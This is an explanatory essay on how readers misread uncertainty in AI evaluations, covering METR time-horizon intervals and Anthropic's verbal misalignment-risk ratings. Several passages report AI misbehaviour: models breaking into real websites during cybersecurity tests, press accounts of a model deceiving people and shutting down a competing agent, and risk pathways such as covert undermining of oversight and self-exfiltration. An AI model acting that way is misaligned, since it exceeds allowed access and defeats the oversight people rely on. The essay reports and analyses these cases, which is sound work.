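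The error bars also omit uncertainty about the choice of curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

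The essay *How to game the METR plot* describes a distortion that lowered one model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did. It substantially changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. In those cases, the interval was too narrow to cover even a reasonable change of method applied to the same data.

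METR reached a more reassuring conclusion about recent models, finding that reasonable choices generally left the estimate inside the interval. But this finding mostly covers choices varied one at a time. When METR corrected Opus 4.6's result for noise and dropped the tasks it had made public, four curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The published interval starts at 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes), so these estimates fall at its very bottom or just below it. METR cautioned against relying on the corrected figures because the noise correction extrapolates beyond the data. The figures still suggest that accounting for the omitted errors is more likely to lower this estimate than to raise it.

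The largest omission from the error bars is the difference between METR's tasks and real work. The bootstrap shows how results might vary with other tasks of the same kind, but METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score. In METR's January 2026 discussion of the metric's limits, one of the original paper's main authors reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely punish mistakes or require cooperation with others, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

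OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks in its actual research that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If these success rates were comparable with METR's, the 50% horizon would be about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside the companies to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that METR-style projections are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

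Those factors compare real work with an extrapolation from a general capability index rather than with horizons METR measured. The company figures also depend on which jobs researchers chose to hand over and how they estimated the jobs' lengths. Even so, gaps of tenfold or more are larger than anything the error bars show. The gaps don't prove the interval wrong, since it never covered this kind of work, but they do count against applying it there.

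### What "95%" refers to

By the standard definition, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the definition gives no probability that it does.

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, tested whether researchers understood confidence intervals. They showed 120 researchers and 476 students in psychology a fictitious 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked them to mark six statements about it as true or false. All six were false under the standard definition, but the researchers endorsed 3.45 of them on average, about as many as first-year students with no training in statistical inference (3.51). Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six.

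Among the researchers, 59% agreed that there was a 95% probability that the true mean lay between 0.1 and 0.4, and 58% agreed that if the experiment were repeated over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases. The second statement reverses the definition, because repeating the experiment changes the interval, not the true mean.

The first statement is less clearly an error. Miller and Ulrich (2016) replied in *Interpreting Confidence Intervals* that some of the six statements are acceptable on a reasonable reading. A Bayesian can give a probability that a particular interval contains the true value, just as they would give a covered coin a 50% probability of being heads. In simple problems with little prior information, that probability is often close to 95%, so the mistake does little harm for everyday purposes.

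METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A policymaker should not quote this as a 95% chance that the horizon is in that range, because METR did not calculate that probability. Only two and a half months earlier, METR had put the previous leading model at about five hours, so a true horizon of 66 hours would have meant a thirteenfold jump in that time. Someone who knew this could reasonably think the top of the interval less likely than the bootstrap alone suggests. The errors that the bootstrap omits also point towards lower values. Even the standard interpretation, that intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, assumes an agreed pool of tasks from which a new study would draw, and METR acknowledges that its pool is not very well defined.

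Some intervals are based on expert judgement, not resampling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi relays one example, METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 for how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving. The definition based on repeated studies does not apply to these judgement intervals.

### The 50% is a success rate

METR's headline result contains two percentages that a hurried reader can easily confuse. In "a 50% time horizon of 12 hours", the 50% is the model's predicted success rate on tasks of that length, not METR's confidence in the 12-hour estimate. The 95% is the confidence level of the interval around that estimate. METR's own wording makes the confusion more likely, because the questions and answers beside its chart define the horizon as the length at which "we'd predict with 50% confidence" that the model could complete the task.

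Readers also misread the 50% when they treat the horizon as a limit. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as based on the longest task that a model can complete, though it then explains the logistic method correctly. The logistic curve has no maximum task length. On the curve with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the model would fail 18% of one-hour tasks and pass 37% of 30-hour tasks.

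A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the uncertainty in a 50% success rate is therefore about which kind of task the model will face.

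Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm that followed METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's task suite would still have plenty of room to measure the model at 80% or 95%. METR partly shares this concern about the standard, and warns that some work needs success rates of 98% or more before anyone would automate it. But METR cannot simply publish a 99% horizon, which it estimates would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost all of them free of faults. For a dangerous capability, 50% may still be a sensible bar, because an attacker who can check the result and try again may not need reliability.

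### The number in the middle

People who see "12 hours (5.3 to 66)" may remember only the 12. METR's chart encouraged this by showing a point's interval only when readers hovered over it (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A METR author wrote of the 4-hour-49-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Revisions also show how uncertain point estimates are. When METR enlarged its task suite, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, so a reader who had paid attention to those intervals would have had little reason to be surprised.

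Someone who remembers only the range has to guess how likely the values inside it are. A guess at the midpoint of 5.3 to 66 hours would be about 36 hours, three times METR's estimate. For Opus 4.5, the midpoint of the first interval is 11 hours, more than double the estimate.

In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) asked people what distribution they thought lay behind a numerical range. The answers varied widely. Some people thought the middle values were most likely, and others treated all the values as equally likely. People who were better with numbers, and people who saw a best estimate along with the range, more often imagined something close to a bell curve.

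METR publishes a best estimate, so its readers may be more inclined to picture a symmetrical bell curve around it. That would mislead them, because the bootstrap results for a strong model have a long tail towards higher values.

Readers can also read their hopes or fears into a vague range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews influenced which values in a range they considered more likely. Skill with numbers and general reasoning ability did not explain the effect. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

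Neither set of studies used AI estimates, but readers could treat a range from 5 to 66 hours in the same way. An investor hoping for rapid automation may settle on a figure near 66 and a sceptic on one near 5, and both can cite the published interval. Either reader can think one end more likely without contradicting the interval, but would misread it by claiming that METR's data favoured that end.

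### Comparing two models

News about AI is often about which model is ahead, but METR considers it pointless to care whether a model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it. On the 228-task suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (117 to 480) and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes (170 to 729). These results don't establish that Opus 4.5 was clearly better, which readers will conclude if they look only at the estimates, or that there was no difference, which they may conclude if they notice how much the intervals overlap.

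Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, found similar trouble among 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine. On a website, each researcher moved one of two averages, with its error bars attached, until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant at the 5% level. About three in ten of those who saw 95% intervals placed them so that the ends just touched. That is much too strict, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance in only about 0.6% of studies if the groups were the same. Two independent 95% intervals of equal length can overlap by about a quarter of their length and still indicate a significant difference.

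Other participants saw standard error bars, which are drawn the same way as 95% intervals but are about half as long. About three in ten again made the ends touch. This time that was too lenient, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 16% of the time. Many participants apparently applied the same visual rule to both kinds of bar.

Many of them also ignored whether the two averages came from the same people or different people. This matters for METR's results because GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 attempted the same tasks. If a bootstrap draw contains many easy tasks, both horizons rise together. Each model's interval includes this shared movement, but it largely cancels when the models are compared, so METR considers its comparisons between models a bit more precise than the separate error bars suggest. Readers would need an interval for the ratio of the two horizons to judge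 the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and they can't calculate it from the two intervals on the chart.

### Hours of human work

A model with a 12-hour horizon may need only a couple of hours for a task that takes a person 12 hours. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which is written for investors, also mistakes the horizon for unattended working time. It told readers that METR had measured how long AI systems can work before making mistakes, and that this "attention span" was doubling about every seven months.

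The hours also measure how long the job takes someone new to the project. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelance contractor who knows nothing about it. An employee who knows the code might finish much sooner, so "12 hours" can overstate how much of that employee's time the model would save. Putting a range around the 12 would not correct a reader who takes the hours to be that employee's.

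### The log axis

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. On a linear axis, the points for all the early models would sit along the bottom of the chart.

METR's logarithmic axis also changes how the error bars look. For Opus 4.6, the upper arm runs from 12 hours to 66 and the lower arm from 12 hours down to 5.3. The upper arm would be eight times as long as the lower one on a linear axis, but it is only about twice as long on METR's. A reader judging by eye could easily miss that the upper end is more than eight working days, while the estimate is a day and a half.

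Equal steps on the chart may not be equal improvements, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units of constant size, the way a temperature scale in degrees Celsius does, so the shape of a curve cannot show whether progress is speeding up.

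Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The doubling was in models' time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed half the time. METR explicitly denies that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

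Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the plot almost matched METR's chart, so the heights of the points may be a good guide to relative ability even where the time labels are wrong.

### What is known despite wide bars

An interval from 5 to 66 hours rules out a great deal, even though its width can suggest that METR knows nothing. Its lower end is about forty times the upper end of METR's interval for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which was 7.5 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluded from it that her forecasts were much too conservative. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. By early March the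 estimate had already reached 12.

METR's main reply to complaints about wide error bars is that the trend is better known than any one point on it. Suppose horizons have grown 10,000-fold, which is a little over 13 doublings. If the latest estimate is twice the true value, the real number is a little over 12, which changes the doubling time by only about 8%. A line fitted to many models is even less sensitive to an error in one estimate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since no change in how it treated human times moved the doubling time by as much as 10%.

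The reply is strongest for the whole period since 2019, over which METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223. It is weaker for recent years, which matter more to anyone planning safeguards. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 with the enlarged suite. For those released since 2024, it was 109 days with the original tasks and 89 with the enlarged suite. By November 2026, METR's estimate was about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. These figures differ partly because METR changed the tasks and perhaps partly because progress sped up, and readers can't tell from the chart alone how much each contributed.

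Forecasts are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes of growth to the data and finds that they match it equally well. If growth stays exponential, the 95% interval for the date a model reaches a horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. If growth is itself accelerating, the interval runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval holds only if its shape of growth is right, so a reader who sees only one will think the date is better known than it is.

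An error that grows with task length could distort the trend even if each model's error bars were narrower. METR has acknowledged that it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025 if it has systematically misjudged the length of its longest tasks, most of which no human has completed under timed conditions. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks. Their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the trend look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

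## Words such as "low" and "very low"

METR publishes the test results behind its time horizons, so outsiders can recalculate them. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and developers mostly describe the risk of one in words. Anthropic's ratings are a good example of how such words are used, because the company has rated similar dangers several times in under a year and one of its changes made the news.

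### Anthropic's ratings

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (Misaligned actions are, roughly, ones that a reasonable person who understood them would object to.) In the full report, Anthropic (2025) wrote "not completely negligible" instead, and by February 2026 the phrase was "not negligible". Taken literally, the last version is a slightly stronger warning, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic meant it as one.

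| Date | Danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
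| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low |

In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for three of its four priority threat models. Directly below the ratings, it wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". This is consistent with the ratings if "low" includes "very low", as "tall" includes "very tall". In August, however, the news was the difference between "low" and "very low".

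Anthropic has also mixed up the two terms. On 25 June 2026 it corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" although a later section called it "very low". Someone who read only the uncorrected summary would have seen no change in August.

The April rating shows that "very low" can cover different levels of risk. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but it was also much more capable than earlier models, and staff let it work with less supervision. The company judged separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It concluded that the overall risk had risen but was still "very low", the same rating as in February. Readers given only the rating would not have known about the increase.

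### Why the misalignment rating rose in August

Anthropic's August argument depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that the company uses to judge and control them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this claim matters so much. If models can't misbehave in secret, the fact that Anthropic has seen no catastrophic misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little to find.

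Recent incidents made that inference look weaker. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed the tests after the events at OpenAI. This suggests that the company could miss warning signs, though it doesn't establish that the models are likely to cause a catastrophe.

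Anthropic attributed the new rating to the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It added, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The system card for Mythos 5.1 again attributed the change to "increased uncertainty". Anthropic kept its case for "very low" but had become less sure of it, so it chose the higher rating.

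Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, to review the draft. The model wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### Whether "AI risks rising" is a misreading

Axios headlined its story "Anthropic sees AI risks rising". A critic could object that Anthropic had only become less certain. That objection holds for some meanings of "risk" but not others, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows.

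Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1%, and the company doesn't know which. At first it gives the higher value a weight of 1%. After the incidents it raises that weight to 10%. The average, or mean, probability changes as follows:

before: 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.02%

after: 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

The most likely value is 0.01% both times, so the company can truthfully write that its arguments likely still support the lower rating. But the mean, which is what Anthropic set out to rate, has risen more than fivefold. The August report defines risk as "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm", and an expected value is a mean.

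The same result holds for a continuous range of values instead of just two. Suppose the company's beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 0.01%. If it is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 10 of the centre, the mean is about 0.027%. If that factor is 30, the mean is about 0.085%. A probability this close to zero has much more room to be higher than to be lower, so wider uncertainty raises the mean.

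The headline is therefore accurate. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk, and in April it had already said that Mythos Preview posed a higher risk than earlier models. Axios also reported that the company still considered the risks low, but left out the remark that the arguments probably still supported "very low". Without that remark, readers could easily suppose that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous than it had previously thought.

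That difference affects what to do next. If the risk had really risen from 0.02% to 0.11%, and the company had been certain of it both times, it would have published the same two words. Further investigation would then be pointless, and only better safeguards would help. In the uncertain case, investigation has a 90% chance of bringing the estimate back down to 0.01% and a 10% chance of uncovering a risk of 1%, which is far worse than the published rating suggested.

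Anthropic was clearer in February, when it called the risk from new kinds of weapon "low" and stated the "substantial uncertainty" separately. In August it used "low" to cover both the risk and the uncertainty, so the word meant different things in the two reports.

The August report also contains a move from "very low" to "low" with a different cause. After discovering the eleven-month gap in biological safeguards it had counted on, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons to "low".

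### What the press made of the change

Other accounts did contradict the report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) divided the dangers into catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, and "smaller hazards". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated this division for security professionals. It gave a model tampering with an organisation's systems as an example of the smaller hazards, and reported that the smaller hazards were the category whose rating had gone up.

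Anthropic's "low" rating concerns catastrophic harm. The company describes the danger as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions "in a way that raises the risk of future significantly harmful outcomes". SC Media's version leaves out that condition, so its readers would think "low" described the risk of a modest problem rather than one of the worst the company considers.

In Japan, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reported that the rating had gone up one level mainly because of behaviour in controlled tests, including deceiving people and shutting down a competing agent, with the cybersecurity evaluations as a further influence. This emphasises what the models had done, whereas Anthropic emphasised how sure it was. "One level" also suggests a scale with steps of known size, which Anthropic's table does not have.

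The Next Web quoted the crucial sentence but then wrote that Anthropic had "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". Anthropic had given no number, and the incident disclosures were new evidence about how far to trust the argument, which is why they could raise the uncertainty. A Benzinga story carried by the trading site Webull was more accurate, reporting that greater uncertainty was part of the reason for the change. It also covered automated research, where Anthropic rated the risk "low" but was less confident than before.

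### Adding and multiplying words

Readers also have trouble checking how Anthropic got from its separate claims to its overall rating. The company treats total misalignment risk as the sum of three parts. The first is harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. The second is harm through unlisted pathways, and the third is harm from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately.

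An overall risk can't be lower than any of the risks it includes. As Mowshowitz noticed, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", which already prevents the overall risk from being "very low". Either the overall rating should have been "low" regardless of the incidents, or "low" in that claim covers a range that includes "very low", as it seemed to in the sentence below the February table. Readers could have told which if Anthropic had given numbers.

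Multiplying values described in such words increases the ambiguity. Each part of the risk through the listed pathways is the product of Anthropic's three factors: probability, harm and unmitigated fraction. For kinds of misalignment that the company already knows about, the LessWrong post lists these values as "high", "low" and "low". Suppose that "high" means nearly certain and that harm is measured as a share of the worst case. If each "low" stands for 10%, the product is 1%. If each stands for 1%, the product is 0.01%, so a tenfold difference in the meaning of "low" makes a hundredfold difference in the result.

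### The numbers that readers attach to words

In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence analyst, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was "a serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. He answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and found that they had also had different odds in mind, ranging from 20% to 80%.

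Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, gathered 20 studies in which doctors, students, science writers and others had put numbers on 52 expressions. The average for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study, though "possible" was clearly an exception. But averages can agree even when individuals don't, so a policymaker reading a risk report may still interpret an expression differently from the average reader.

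Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" moves an expression roughly half the remaining distance towards 0% or 100%. If "low probability" means 12% to somebody, "very low probability" should mean about 6%. By this rule, a reader would take the August change from "very low" to "low" as a doubling of the probability, but Anthropic might have meant a 10% increase or a tenfold one.

The same collection suggests that readers may give these phrases much higher numbers than a developer intends. The lowest average reading for any phrase that combined "probability" with a modifier was about 6%. Anthropic would be unlikely to call the risk very low if it believed that its models had a 6% chance of contributing to a global catastrophe. But the report gives no number for the rating, so a reader who guesses 6% does not contradict it.

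Evidence on smaller risks comes from medicine. European guidelines for drug leaflets define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) tested how 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering drugs interpreted such terms. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was a rare side effect put its likelihood at 18% on average. Those who instead saw the figure of 0.04% put it at 2.1%, which was much closer but still about fifty times too high.

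How people interpret a probability word also depends on how common they think the event is and how serious it would be, as Weber and Hilton (1990) found in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people gave higher numbers to the same expression when the outcome was more severe. An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe and has no obvious base rate, so these studies are little help in predicting what probability readers of a risk report will assign to a word such as "low".

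The phrase "but not negligible" also shifts readers' attention from the catastrophe not happening, which "very low" emphasizes, to the chance that it will. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, told people either that there was "some possibility" a treatment would help a patient or that it was "quite uncertain". People judged the probabilities to be similar, but most recommended the treatment after the first phrase and most advised against it after the second. A journalist who shortens the February rating to "very low" may make readers less inclined to act, while barely changing the probability they infer.

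### Why readers ignore the glossary

An obvious remedy is to define the words, but existing definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20% and "unlikely" for 20% to 45%. They would therefore call an event with a probability of 15% "very unlikely", while the IPCC would call it "unlikely".

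Defining probability words in a separate table has little effect on how readers understand them. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers interpreted the IPCC's sentences. Their interpretations differed widely from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the table in front of them. They took words for high probabilities to mean something lower than the IPCC intended, and words for low probabilities to mean something higher.

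In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pull towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to English or to American students.

Arithmetic may partly explain why readers' average estimate is higher than the writer's. If a writer means 3%, a reader can guess too low by at most 3 percentage points but too high by as much as 97. Suppose half of all readers take the word to mean 1% and the other half 15%. Their average is 8%, even though nobody was deliberately cautious. A reader who isn't sure how strongly the writer meant a word may also settle on a more moderate figure. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012), a study of the American public by Budescu, Por and Broomell, found that interpretations also varied with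 people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

A glossary does little to prevent this, because readers think they already know what "unlikely" means and don't look it up. Printing the number next to the word removes the need to look anything up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested different ways of showing the numbers with 924 people, using the American intelligence standard. Some participants saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Others could open the full table in a new window or see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and a control group had no definitions.

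Only the ranges in brackets helped substantially. With them, people's interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time, compared with 32% in the control group. Some of this improvement may come from readers copying the number on the screen, but those readers still received the right number. About a third of answers missed the intended range even with the brackets. In the 24-country study, printing the range beside the word also brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions and made readings in different languages more alike.

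These scales would need changing before AI developers could use them. The lowest band of the American standard is 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's lowest covers everything under 1%. Risks of one in a hundred thousand and one in two hundred would both fall into the IPCC's bottom category, though the second is 500 times larger, which matters greatly when the outcome is a catastrophe. The experiments on climate and intelligence terms provide little evidence on whether readers can tell such small probabilities apart, and the drug study suggests that they find it difficult even with numbers.

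### What developers define

Anthropic is more exact about the size of the harm than about its probability. In February it explained that the sabotage it worried about could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% of its previous level. Neither the ratings table nor the summary around it gives a probability for "very low". As an example of "very unlikely", the company said sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work.

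Because the harm is itself an increase in a probability, readers can attach "very low" to the wrong event. In a made-up example, the risk of a global catastrophe is 2%, and serious sabotage would raise it to 3%. A 1% chance of sabotage then adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. One reader might apply "very low" to the chance of sabotage and another to the added risk of catastrophe, which is a hundred times smaller.

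OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines severe harm in numbers, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It assigns no probabilities to its High and Critical levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise describes its critical capability levels in words.

Like the ratings, developers' safety policies can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use somewhere in the AI industry would have scored 54%, so companies could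 make up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science.

### The case for words

Developers can reasonably avoid numbers because a figure such as 0.01% looks like a measurement, and nobody has measured these risks. Anthropic calls the danger from new kinds of weapon "an inherently uncertain threat model". The LessWrong post calls many of the company's arguments about misalignment "hand-wavy" and based on best guesses. If one well-informed employee put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 100,000, publishing a figure in between would hide their disagreement and give journalists a number to quote without its caveats.

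The word "low" also hides disagreement. A developer could instead publish a judgement interval, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, with our best guess at 1 in 10,000". The width of the range would show how uncertain the developer is. Critics could also dispute the range, whereas they would have to guess what "low" means before disputing it.

Some evidence suggests that numbers carry useful information even when they come from judgement alone. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to match the categories of common verbal scales. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the words would have removed useful detail.

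The study doesn't settle the matter for AI catastrophes, because its forecasters answered questions whose outcomes became known, so researchers could score their forecasts. No one can score a developer's estimate of one in ten thousand the same way, and the difference between that and one in twenty thousand may not reflect any real skill. The study is a good argument against reducing every estimate to a handful of words, but it doesn't justify giving estimates to several decimal places.

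Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities*, found that most speakers preferred to express uncertainty in words, while most listeners preferred to receive numbers. Writing "low (roughly 1 in 1,000, but possibly ten times higher)" would satisfy both, and would have let Anthropic show in August that its range had widened but its best guess had not changed.

### When a chatbot reads the word first

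Many people will read these ratings in a language model's summary, so the model's interpretation also matters. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) had ten models assign numbers to statements in which a speaker expressed uncertainty. Seven assigned numbers much as people do.

However, prior knowledge affected the models' answers more than people's. The models were supposed to report how certain the speaker was, but their answers shifted depending on whether the statement was true. A chatbot with a similar bias might interpret a developer's "very unlikely" as a higher or lower probability depending on what its training data suggest about AI risk. Those models are now more than two years old, and current ones may more reliably separate the speaker's certainty from their own prior knowledge.

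A summary can also omit the word. The AI-generated entry in the OECD monitor mentions "increased concerns over AI misalignment" but not the rating, so its readers don't learn that Anthropic still called the risk low. The entry's reason for keeping Model 2 in-house also differs from the one Anthropic gave Axios. Anthropic said that the model was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release.

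## "Cannot rule out" and "found no significant effect"

The common phrases "cannot rule out" and "found no significant effect" report only what the evidence failed to show, whereas a word such as "low" gives at least a rough idea of how probable a danger is. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability has not shown that its model lacks it, but readers can easily mistake the phrase for evidence that the capability exists. Researchers who "found no significant effect" have not shown that a model helps people, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the model makes no difference.

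### What "cannot rule out" asserts

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. It could truthfully write "we cannot rule out the capability" whether its estimate was 6% or 95%. Readers can infer only that the estimate is above 5%, and only if they know the developer's rule.

Setting the line so low can make sense. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from lacking safeguards that were needed. Safeguards are worth having when the probability of the capability, *p*, satisfies

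p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the line is at 5%.

Anthropic's safety policy worked this way in 2025, though without a number. It required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained, for any model that the company had not yet determined to be far enough below it.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A model that fails a rule-out test almost certainly lacks the capability, but a model that passes may still lack it. Rule-in tests are harder to pass and usually need human volunteers, so they are slower and harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A strong score on a rule-out test mainly removes a reason to think the model is safe, rather than giving a reason to think it is dangerous.

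### Astra in August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and continued testing.

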